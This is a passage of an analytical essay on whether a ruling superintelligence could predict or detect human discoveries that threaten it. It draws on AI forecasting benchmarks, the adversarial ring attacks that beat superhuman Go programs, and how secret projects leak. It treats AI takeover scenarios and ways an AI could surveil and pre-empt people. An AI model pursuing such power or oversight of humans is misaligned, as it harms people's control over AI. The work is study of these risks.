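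Felin and Holweg write about AI that learns to predict text, and their argument depends on such systems being confined to existing data. When published figures for lift seemed wrong, the Wrights collected their own data by building a wind tunnel and testing about 200 small wings. A superintelligence could also test a theory and collect new data. Jedlička describes present systems that generate and criticise hypotheses, and others that run experiments with robotic equipment, though still with human oversight and important limitations.

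The Wrights' airplane is also a weak example of an unforeseeable discovery. Samuel Langley, another American, twice tried to launch a piloted aircraft in late 1903, and Alberto Santos-Dumont flew one of his own design in Paris in 1906. An observer in 1900 who noticed that several capable people were working on flight and that engines were getting lighter could have predicted the airplane in outline.

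However, the argument does point to a problem for an incumbent that chooses projects by how promising they look. People with different beliefs will investigate things that it has set aside. Suppose it gives each of a million strange projects a one-in-a-million chance of success, and these estimates are accurate. It can reasonably ignore any particular project, but if humans try all of them, one will succeed on average. The incumbent could avoid this by trying unpromising ideas too, though most of that effort would go into failures. Humans would face the same failures with fewer resources, and they would need enough people willing to spend years on projects that a more intelligent system considered almost worthless.

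### Waiting for experiments

An incumbent may have the right idea and still not know that it works. Luuk argues that physical experiments limit how quickly any intelligence can gain knowledge. A new drug takes days or weeks to synthesise, weeks or months to test for toxicity, and years to study in patients. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but detected it only in 2012. Running experiments in parallel helps only up to a point, because researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment.

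Luuk supports the argument with a simple model in which intelligence is the ability to choose good hypotheses. With probability β, a researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance of choosing a productive one is:

π = β + (1 − β)*r*

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. If one hypothesis in 100 is productive, the superintelligence succeeds in about 90 per cent of its tests and the ordinary researcher in about 11 per cent. The superintelligence therefore progresses roughly eight times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches an upper limit of nine (0.9/0.1).

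The number nine comes entirely from the chosen values of β. Luuk also simulates a nearly random researcher with a β of 0.0009, which raises the limit to 1,000. Nobody knows which β would describe a human chemist choosing among 10³³ molecules, so the model does not show that a superintelligence's advantage would be small. The model's more important assumption is that a test takes equally long whoever runs it. In the simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

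An incumbent is unlikely to invent everything first in fields that depend on slow experiments. Human researchers would face the same delays, and they would probably have fewer laboratories and choose worse experiments, but they need only one result that the incumbent lacks. Suppose there are 10,000 equally promising experiments, each lasting two years, and the incumbent can run 1,000 at a time. It would need 20 years to run them all. A human group that chose one at random and started at the same time would have a 90 per cent chance of choosing one outside the incumbent's first batch. Such an experiment would most likely lead nowhere, but if it worked, the incumbent would not yet have the result.

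Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital fields, where a test may take only as long as a computation. He also treats mathematics as an exception, though finding a proof takes time and a theorem gives no control over the physical world until somebody uses it to build something. AI research is largely digital, so an incumbent could probably explore designs for a newcomer much faster than it could explore new materials or medicines. It would be more vulnerable to surprises in hardware. If an untested material made it possible to build powerful chips in a small workshop, the incumbent might know how to design the newcomer but be wrong about who could run it.

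## How well AI systems forecast scientific results so far

An incumbent superintelligence that has not made a discovery itself can still try to predict that humans will make it. Researchers have begun to test how well current AI systems do this. Most of the tests use discoveries made after a language model's knowledge cut-off, the date of the latest text in its training data. Researchers turn these discoveries into questions and compare the model's answers with what happened.

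A superintelligence would presumably forecast better than any of these models, so their scores are closer to a lower limit on what it could foresee than to an estimate of it. The differences between the scores are more informative, because they indicate which kinds of forecast are hard for systems with extensive scientific knowledge and whether newer models do better on them.

### Four questions about each discovery

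Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test from 4,760 advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The advances in natural science come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards. There are up to four kinds of question about each advance:

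The yes-or-no questions are about whether a result will appear by a certain date. Many have a second version with a detail changed so that the paper no longer supports the claim, which makes the correct answer "no".

Multiple choice: Which of four technical approaches will produce the result?

Open-ended: How could one solve the problem? Another language model marks the proposal out of 10.

Date: In which month will the result become public?

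One advance was a December 2025 finding about the receptor on which morphine and fentanyl act. In mice, a compound that favoured one step in the receptor's signalling over the reverse step strengthened pain relief from both drugs without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered that this would not happen by December 2025 because such a specific finding was unlikely so soon. From four possible approaches, it chose drugs that activate the receptor only weakly. It expected the discovery in November 2029, almost four years after it was made.

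The table shows how each of the six models did on advances after its own cut-off, so the models were not all tested on the same questions.

| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended (out of 10) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 79% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 59% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
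| GPT-4o | 52% | 53% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 47% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 43% | 3.5 | 4 months late |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | | |

All six models recognised the right approach much more often than chance, and GPT-5.4, the newest, recognised it far more often than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. On the yes-or-no questions, no model did much better than chance, and GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4o.

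The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions test more than foresight. On a sample of 500 advances, Wu and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 search the whole web, where it could find the published papers. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose to 96 per cent, but it still answered only 60 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly. In one case it found the right paper about metal catalysts but overlooked that the altered question was about particles smaller than two nanometres.

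The forecast dates were also late partly because the collection includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly judges that each of a hundred possible discoveries will probably take until 2029. A few will happen to come early, and only those can enter the collection, so the forecaster will look too cautious. An incumbent would still be at risk, since the discoveries that come early are the ones most likely to catch it unprepared.

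To test whether the models did badly because they had not read the relevant papers, Wu and colleagues gave them a web search that returned only material from before each model's cut-off. They scored the predicted dates by e^(−0.1*d*), where *d* is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1 and an error of seven months scores about 0.5. For GPT-5.4, 123 of the 500 sampled advances came after the cut-off. On these, the restricted search raised its date score only from 0.24 to 0.31, and its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 82 to 77 per cent. An unrestricted search raised the date score to 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained almost nothing from the restricted search.

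An incumbent therefore could not count on foreseeing discoveries just by reading everything humans had published. However, the experiment varied how much the models could read, not how well they could reason, so it does not test Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, that a much better reasoner would get far more out of the same evidence.

The comparison with people gives some reason to think that better forecasts were possible. It used 100 advances in AI, and the participants saw the same evidence as GPT-4o, which had a restricted search. The participants correctly answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions and 67 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 52.5 and 40 per cent for GPT-4o. They scored 0.65 on dates and GPT-4o scored 0.54, which correspond to errors of about four and six months respectively.

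The participants answered after many of the advances had already happened, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, they may have half-remembered some. More importantly, GPT-4o was the only model in the comparison, and it is two generations old. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o on the multiple-choice questions in the full test, and stronger models have come out since. The result shows that better forecasts than GPT-4o's were possible from the available evidence, but not that people still forecast AI research better than the best AI systems.

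### Picking the result that came out

In other tests, models have beaten experts. An early example is BrainBench, which Luo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They paired abstracts of recent neuroscience papers with altered versions that kept the background and methods but changed the findings. Language models that are now long out of date picked the real version 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for 171 neuroscience experts.

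Language models can also forecast results in AI research, although they needed special training to do so. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models to predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers would perform better on more benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs was newer than the main model's knowledge cut-off. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got about 52 per cent right, even when it could look up older papers. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it got 77 per cent right.

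The model saw each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong. Random guessing would therefore score 25 per cent rather than 50, so the untrained GPT-4.1 may have been slightly better at forecasting than its score implies.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing to judge 45 pairs from their own specialities, with five researchers on each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). Because the sample is small, the system's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 78 per cent, so the human comparison is much less secure than the result on the full test. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 60 per cent, but those researchers were picked after their results were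 known.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the system was simply choosing whichever idea seemed newer, which would often be right because authors usually report that their new method beats the old one. Its accuracy did not depend on whether the newer idea won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. On unpublished projects, which could not have been in its training data, it was right 63.6 per cent of the time.

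An incumbent could train on the whole history of human research in the same way, and would probably gain more from it. The same 6,000 examples raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45 to 54 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited more because it reasoned better and knew more recent research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards. If small models can learn this skill well, an incumbent could screen large numbers of human ideas with little compute.

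### Why choosing is easier than inventing

In all these tests, the model is given an idea that somebody else has already had. BrainBench names the brain region, the experiment and two possible findings. The model only has to pick the real finding, which it can often do from knowing how similar experiments turn out. To predict the paper in detail before anyone had thought of it, a model would also have to come up with the experiment. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster had the same problem, because predicting the wheel required thinking of it first. Once somebody had described a wheel and a sledge, it would have been easy to guess which would roll better.

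A model that can usually tell a real discovery from a false one may still be unlikely to find it among many candidates. For a rough estimate, suppose a model picks the real discovery over any false alternative 81 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If it runs a knock-out tournament among 1,024 candidates, the real discovery has to win ten rounds in a row, and the chance of this is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 per cent. With about a million candidates, it has to win 20 rounds, and the chance is about 1.5 per cent.

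These chances are low, but a random pick from a million candidates would succeed only one time in a million. A forecaster of this kind could therefore help an incumbent decide what to investigate first. The calculation also assumes that the real discovery is on the list, and the most surprising inventions may not be.

The results of Wu and colleagues support the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 chose the right approach from four options 79 per cent of the time, but its own proposals scored only 5.0 out of 10. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, scores rose from 2.9 to 6.2 for specificity and from 2.4 to 4.9 for novelty, but only from 2.2 to 3.3 for "alignment". Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models write richer proposals without getting much closer to what scientists actually do. They may be right, but their marking instructions define alignment as whether a proposal addresses the stated problem.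 A low score may therefore mean that the model failed to address the problem, rather than that it chose a different solution from the scientists.

### Knowing which forecasts to trust

An incumbent could use an unreliable forecaster if it knew which forecasts to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all taken from papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the equipment, conditions and measurements, and asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, an explanation or a number.

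The 15 models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, and human experts about 20 per cent. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while notes the models wrote for themselves often lowered it. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions and lowest when the answer was a number, which also suggests that choosing from given answers is easier than producing one.

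The experts and the models differed much more in how well they judged their own forecasts. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and about 80 per cent of the time on those they considered highly predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome.

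The experts' skill at knowing which of their forecasts are sound would be very useful to an incumbent, which could rely on its forecasts for the predictable experiments and send inspectors only to the others. A forecaster with the same average accuracy but without this skill would have to send inspectors everywhere. Present models sometimes have the skill. On the multiple-choice questions of Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by only about three percentage points on average, but it was much too confident on the yes-or-no questions.

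AI has done better in general forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts questions about future events to both models and people. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. On this scale, which is half as long as the one described earlier, always answering fifty-fifty scores 0.25. The institute extrapolated that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026. These figures are a year old, and newer models may already have closed the gap.

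Questions in forecasting tournaments mostly concern events that somebody has already defined, such as whether a price will pass a certain level by June. Skill at answering them would help an incumbent predict broad developments, such as whether a particular laboratory will double its spending on chips this year. It would help less in predicting an invention that nobody has yet thought to ask about.

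### Writing the paper in advance

A harder test is to have a model write the abstract of a paper that does not yet exist. For *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) assembled about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. The model receives the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that most influenced a paper, and must write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 rates how close the result is to the original from 1 to 10.

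GPT-5 scored the predictions on a scale where a paraphrase of the real abstract gets 10 and a random paper from the same broad category gets 1.3. Its own predictions averaged 5.6, compared with 4.3 for using one of the influential earlier papers as the prediction. Access to the rest of the earlier literature raised GPT-5's average to 5.9. Because GPT-5 was judging its own predictions, the scores may be biased towards its own style.

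Some predictions came very close. A paper from September 2025 describes how to find a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates whether the supplied text answers a question. The version of GPT-5 that could search earlier literature had a knowledge cut-off about a year before the paper appeared, yet it proposed much the same method, which it called "Answerability Directions". The proposal scored 9 out of 10.

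This is nearly a detailed prediction, but the task helped the model a lot. It revealed which half-dozen earlier works the authors would build on, including work on unanswerable questions and on directions inside language models. An incumbent would have this information only if it could see what a team was reading, in which case a reading list might reveal a project some time before the team had any results.

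For papers without such hints, the evidence is less encouraging. *InquiTree* (2026) tests AI research agents on 30 papers and finds that they falter on those published after their knowledge cut-off. It concludes that the agents are good at retrieving and combining existing knowledge but cannot yet reliably go beyond it. That conclusion is tentative because the sample is so small.

### Models that have read only old texts

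Another approach is to train a model only on old texts and see whether it can reach discoveries that came later. The model has to be trained from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, telling a modern model to forget later knowledge does not reliably remove it, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained one of the largest models of this kind, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including scientific journals and patents. They measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930 than to those of earlier events. The difference was especially marked for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

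Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, or the xerography patent of 1942. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. They report no results for these tests. Their closest result is in programming, which did not exist in 1930. After seeing a few example Python programs, the model could write some very simple new ones. Its best result was turning a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it, by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

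A convincing test would be hard to run, because later knowledge leaks into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues found, for example, that Talkie had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events, since a correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests that the training data included later text. The check works only if the model can also answer questions about earlier events, because a model that couldn't recall any events would pass even if its training data had leaks.

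A model that arrived at general relativity from what was known in 1911 would have finished a theory that was already under way. By then, Einstein had published early ideas about gravity and acceleration, and astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. This would be a weaker achievement than the one in Yudkowsky's apple example, but a more relevant one, because an incumbent would want to do something similar with human research.

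Comparing a series of models with different training cut-offs may be the best way to measure how predictions of discoveries get worse further into the future. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides such a series for scientific and technical text, with a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained only on papers, patents and web pages that existed by the end of that year. These models fill in missing words and are far too limited to make discoveries, but larger models built in the same way could show whether a discovery becomes predictable ten years ahead, one year ahead or only once it is nearly finished.

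### Predictable findings and surprising ones

Tests so far have mostly measured how well AI systems predict what humans will discover, but it also helps to consider who is in a position to discover it. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built models that account for which scientists know about which subjects. For example, scientists are more likely to discover soon that a material can generate electricity from heat if some chemist has worked on both the material and that property, or has a co-author who has. Including this information about scientists improved the prediction of future discoveries by up to 400 per cent over models that used only the content of papers. The improvement was greatest for subjects with little literature.

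An incumbent could do this using only publication records. It would not need to measure anyone's neurons, so chaos in the brain would be less of an obstacle. It would get a list of likely discoveries and the people most likely to make them, which it could use to decide where to look.

The discoveries this method predicts best may not be the important ones. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines*, Shi and Evans (2023) examined tens of millions of papers and patents and built a model that predicts which subjects a paper will combine and which journals it will cite together. Papers and patents with combinations to which the model assigned a low probability were more likely to be among the most cited 10 per cent. Such work most often came from scientists in one field who solved a problem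 for readers in a distant one.

A model of who is well placed to innovate would tend to miss these people. For example, an incumbent that ranked battery researchers by their experience with batteries would put a visiting membrane specialist near the bottom.

Ajith and colleagues found a related weakness when they used their models to simulate a year of AI research. The models predicted which researchers would work together, which earlier papers they would build on, and what they would write. The simulated papers were less varied and less novel than the real ones from the same period. An incumbent that relied on such a simulation would get a fair picture of ordinary research but underestimate how far human researchers depart from it.

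A system can therefore score well on average and still miss the discoveries that matter most. Suppose it foresees 95 per cent of 1,000 ordinary discoveries but only five of the ten that could hurt it. Its overall score is still about 95 per cent. None of the tests above reports a separate score for discoveries that would shift power from one group to another, and testers would probably struggle to identify enough of them.

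This evidence is limited because citations measure attention from other scientists, and a much-cited paper may pose no threat to an incumbent. The improbable combinations were also improbable only according to a particular statistical model, and a superintelligence that understood the subjects might have expected many of them. The history of multiple discovery suggests that some discoveries are predictable, since many people work on problems they already know are important.

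An incumbent could also look for the unlikely combinations itself. Sourati and Evans tuned their models to avoid the crowd, and the models produced promising hypotheses that human scientists were unlikely to reach for a long time. How much work this takes depends on how finely one divides science. Ajith and colleagues sort AI papers into 202 topics, which make 20,301 possible pairs. Only 4,334 of the pairs had at least ten papers in either of the two years they compared. An incumbent could easily set a team of researchers to work on each of the roughly 16,000 others. But there are more than 1.3 million ways to combine three topics, and even if the incumbent found the right combination, it would know only where to look, not what the humans working there would find.

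## Superhuman Go programs that lost to unexpected play

The models in the forecasting tests are at best slightly better than human experts. Programs that play Go are far better than human experts, yet people have beaten some of them with play they misjudged. These wins are the clearest example so far of humans surprising a system much better than themselves, although a Go program has only one skill and no power.

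In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How a Go program chooses a move

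KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and produces a *policy*, which gives each possible move a probability of being played, and a *value*, which estimates the chance of winning. The search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Each pass through them is called a visit. At every position along the way, programs of this kind follow the move with the highest score on some version of this formula:

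*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average value the search has found for the move, *P* is the move's probability under the policy, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of those visits that tried this move, and *c* is a constant. After a set number of visits, the program usually plays the move it has tried most.

The formula makes the search neglect moves to which the policy assigns a low probability. If two moves have the same *Q*, a move with a probability of one in 10,000 that the search has never tried gets the same score as a move with a probability of one in ten that it has already tried 999 times.

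KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts its policy to match the moves that the search chose, and its value estimates to match who won. If a type of position rarely arises in these games, the value estimates for it can be badly wrong and stay uncorrected. A longer search helps only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

### Move 78

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It won the first three but lost the fourth, in which Lee's 78th move stunned many experts. Google, DeepMind's owner, said the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that, according to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, but its value network still estimated its chance of winning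 at about 70 per cent. He said the estimate fell sharply only at move 87.

AlphaGo then began to play badly. Kierulf notes in *Wishful Thinking* that it made threats an opponent could easily refute, and he connects this with its maximising its chance of winning rather than its score. AlphaGo resigned the game, but won the fifth and took the match 4–1. A few months later, a member of the DeepMind team said the team had fixed the weakness.

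Google gives the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for a human playing move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo played. A program can therefore find moves that humans are very unlikely to play. Lee's move won him one game but no lasting advantage. It shows that a program can overlook a good reply, and that several moves can pass before its evaluation reflects the damage.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

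The attacks on KataGo were more systematic. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The attacks could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. KataGo itself did not learn from the games.

The attacking program started with a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program assumes that its opponent plays the way it does. Since a random player almost never beats a strong one, the attacker first faced early versions of KataGo, then later versions and longer KataGo searches as it improved.

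The first attack exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. The attacking program got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing too early, and the attack lost all 1,000 of its next games. They repeated the training against the repaired program and obtained an entirely different attack.

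In this second attack, the attacking program places a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacking program's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
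| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made its losing mistake with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

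The attacking program beat KataGo despite being poor at Go. Tony Wang, who describes himself as a novice, beat it in both their games, and it ranked as a weak amateur after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Training it still took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

### Why KataGo misjudged the rings

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the fault lay in how its network processes the board. The network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, and the information that a group has an eye spreads along the group one step at a time. In a ring, that information could travel all the way round, and a network that had learned to judge ordinary groups might misread it. A comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1 per cent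 of games. With so few examples, training was unlikely to produce a more complicated method that handled them correctly.

The weakness had been noticed before the attacking program exploited it. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum discussion started by RobertJasiek, KataGo's developer recalls testing several other Go programs when the weakness first came to light, in about 2020 or 2021, and finding that all of them misjudged rings in the same way. The attacking program added a reliable way to make such a rare position appear. Wang and colleagues believe that nobody had exploited the weakness before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

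An incumbent superintelligence could make a similar mistake. It might know of a flaw in its own judgement and leave it unfixed because the circumstances that expose it almost never arise. This would be reasonable if they arose only by chance, but not if somebody could bring them about.

### An amateur repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, studied records of the attacking program's games and learned to use its method. Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go playing AI using a simple trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. *Human games*, the project's own record, lists his 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the KGS Go server. Pelrine won 14 of them without computer help during play. In the other game he captured the ring, but KataGo was so far ahead that it won anyway.

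He also won after giving the same program nine free stones at the start, enough for a top human player to beat practically any opponent. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they were set to 100,000 visits per move. He won six of nine further games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

The attacking program had trained only against KataGo. When Wang and colleagues tested it without further training, it won just 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against a third program, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who understood the principle of the attack and could adapt it to a different opponent, did better against Leela Zero.

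The method used in these games came from a machine that, according to Vice, had played over a million games to find a blind spot, so the games do not show that unaided human insight can defeat a superhuman system. But human innovation as defined here includes work done with AI tools, and in this case the tool was much weaker than its target.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began to start 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the repaired KataGo, and their program used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

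Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was Wu's continuing training on hand-picked positions. For the second, they trained KataGo and an attacking program in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to resist each new attack before the next. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. If Wu's explanation was complete, using this network should have removed the weakness.

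After each defence they trained new attacks:

| Defence | New attack | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, to December 2023 | Modified ring | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Same | "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits |
| Hand-picked positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attack in the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Same | Ring attack trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
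| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The gift attack, which does not use a ring, exploits KataGo's tendency to give up two stones needlessly in positions where a rule against repeating an earlier position stops it from recapturing. The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the ring weakness, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only against itself may not explore positions it never tries to create.

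The defences still made KataGo harder to beat. Without them, the original attack won 72 per cent of games even at ten million visits, whereas with them the separately trained attack in the table had almost stopped working at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, but learning to resist one attack did little to prepare KataGo for the next variation.

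Tseng and colleagues published the study, with the same conclusion, at the 2025 AAAI conference. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original KataGo attack as an example of the problem. It also describes MADRID, a faster method that looks for situations an agent handles badly and doesn't need to train an opponent. KataGo has presumably continued to improve, so these win rates may not hold for its newest versions.

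### What carries over to an incumbent

Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Similarly, an incumbent's excellent record over millions of decisions might be little evidence of how it would handle a situation that an opponent had designed to be unlike all of them. Tseng and colleagues argue that such gaps should be easier to remove in Go than in most other domains. The rules allow few moves, the programs are far above human level, and they train against an opponent that is trying to win. There are many more ways to create an unfamiliar situation outside a board game.

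Several incumbent superintelligences would not necessarily make up for one another's weaknesses. Different teams built KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and at least three other programs with the ring weakness, but they trained them in broadly similar ways. Superintelligences with similar training might also share a blind spot. If they did, their agreement that humans posed no threat would be weak evidence that this was true.

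There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison. KataGo's network did not change between games, so Pelrine could use the same trick 15 times. A general system that lost once would presumably analyse the loss, and the cause would not be hard to find, since people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still looking for weaknesses.

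This objection is strongest for losses that an incumbent can survive. An incumbent has to notice a defeat to learn from it, and KataGo's estimates often didn't reflect the danger until the ring was nearly lost. If humans used a blind spot to sabotage one power station, the incumbent could repair the station and correct its judgement, but if they used it to get a newcomer running, the incumbent might learn too late.

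Humans would also have far fewer attempts. The attacking program could lose to KataGo hundreds of thousands of times without consequences, and Pelrine needed practice too. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that when he tried to copy the later attacks, he succeeded with one modified ring only after more than 20 failures. He succeeded with the larger ring on his third attempt, against a KataGo searching eight times as much. His gift attacks against a KataGo with 256 or 512 visits all failed. If we treat his attempts as equally likely to succeed, which is crude because he was learning, a single try would have had roughly a 5 per cent chance with the first ring and a one-in-three chance with the larger one. A group plotting against an incumbent might get only one try, and a failure would reveal the method.

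The group could practise on a different system. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop a method on a public system and transfer it to a private one, much as Pelrine did with Leela Zero. Humans who had kept older AI models could look for weaknesses in those and hope the incumbent shared them. But different versions of KataGo had partly different weaknesses. Attacks that beat the latest version also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against an earlier one. An incumbent that had redesigned itself several times might have little in common with any model that humans had kept.

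An incumbent has better access to itself than any attacker does, so it could run the same kind of search first, training thousands of programs to defeat copies of itself and correcting whatever weaknesses they found. The nine rounds of attack and defence suggest that this would reduce the gaps without eliminating them, at least for systems built like KataGo. As with inventions, the incumbent would have difficulty searching everywhere, and it would practise only against attacks that its own search had produced.

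For human attackers, access may matter more than intelligence. A program that loses to novices was able to find KataGo's weakness because it could query KataGo's network without limit. An incumbent superintelligence could deny humans such access by preventing them from obtaining a copy of it and limiting how often they could test its reactions, although anyone it governed would still see some of what it did.

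## Secret projects and the chance of detecting them

An incumbent superintelligence that has failed to predict a discovery may still notice people working on it. A hidden project's *detection footprint* is the people, chips, power, purchases, communications and sudden silences that can reveal it to an observer. The observer can notice a project without understanding it, as with the warehouse that drew as much electricity as a town.

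A project's chips and electricity use indicate how much computing it does, while its unusual purchases may indicate what it is trying to build. People with rare skills are hard to hide from anyone who knows their field. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union put German nuclear scientists to work on its bomb. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a once-secret account that the CIA released in 1994, describes how traces of these scientists, combined with other scraps of information, helped reveal the early Soviet programme. Silence is also part of a project's footprint, but only an observer who remembers what used to be there will notice it.

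### The silence of the American physicists

During the Second World War, the editors of the American journal *Physical Review* feared that German scientists would use American research to build an atomic bomb. APS News (2024) reports that the editors withheld papers relevant to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, until 1946.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals and correctly concluded that there was a secret project, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of a history by David Holloway. Flerov had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and he was now an air force lieutenant. He followed uranium research in his spare moments on active duty, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet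 Union start its own project.

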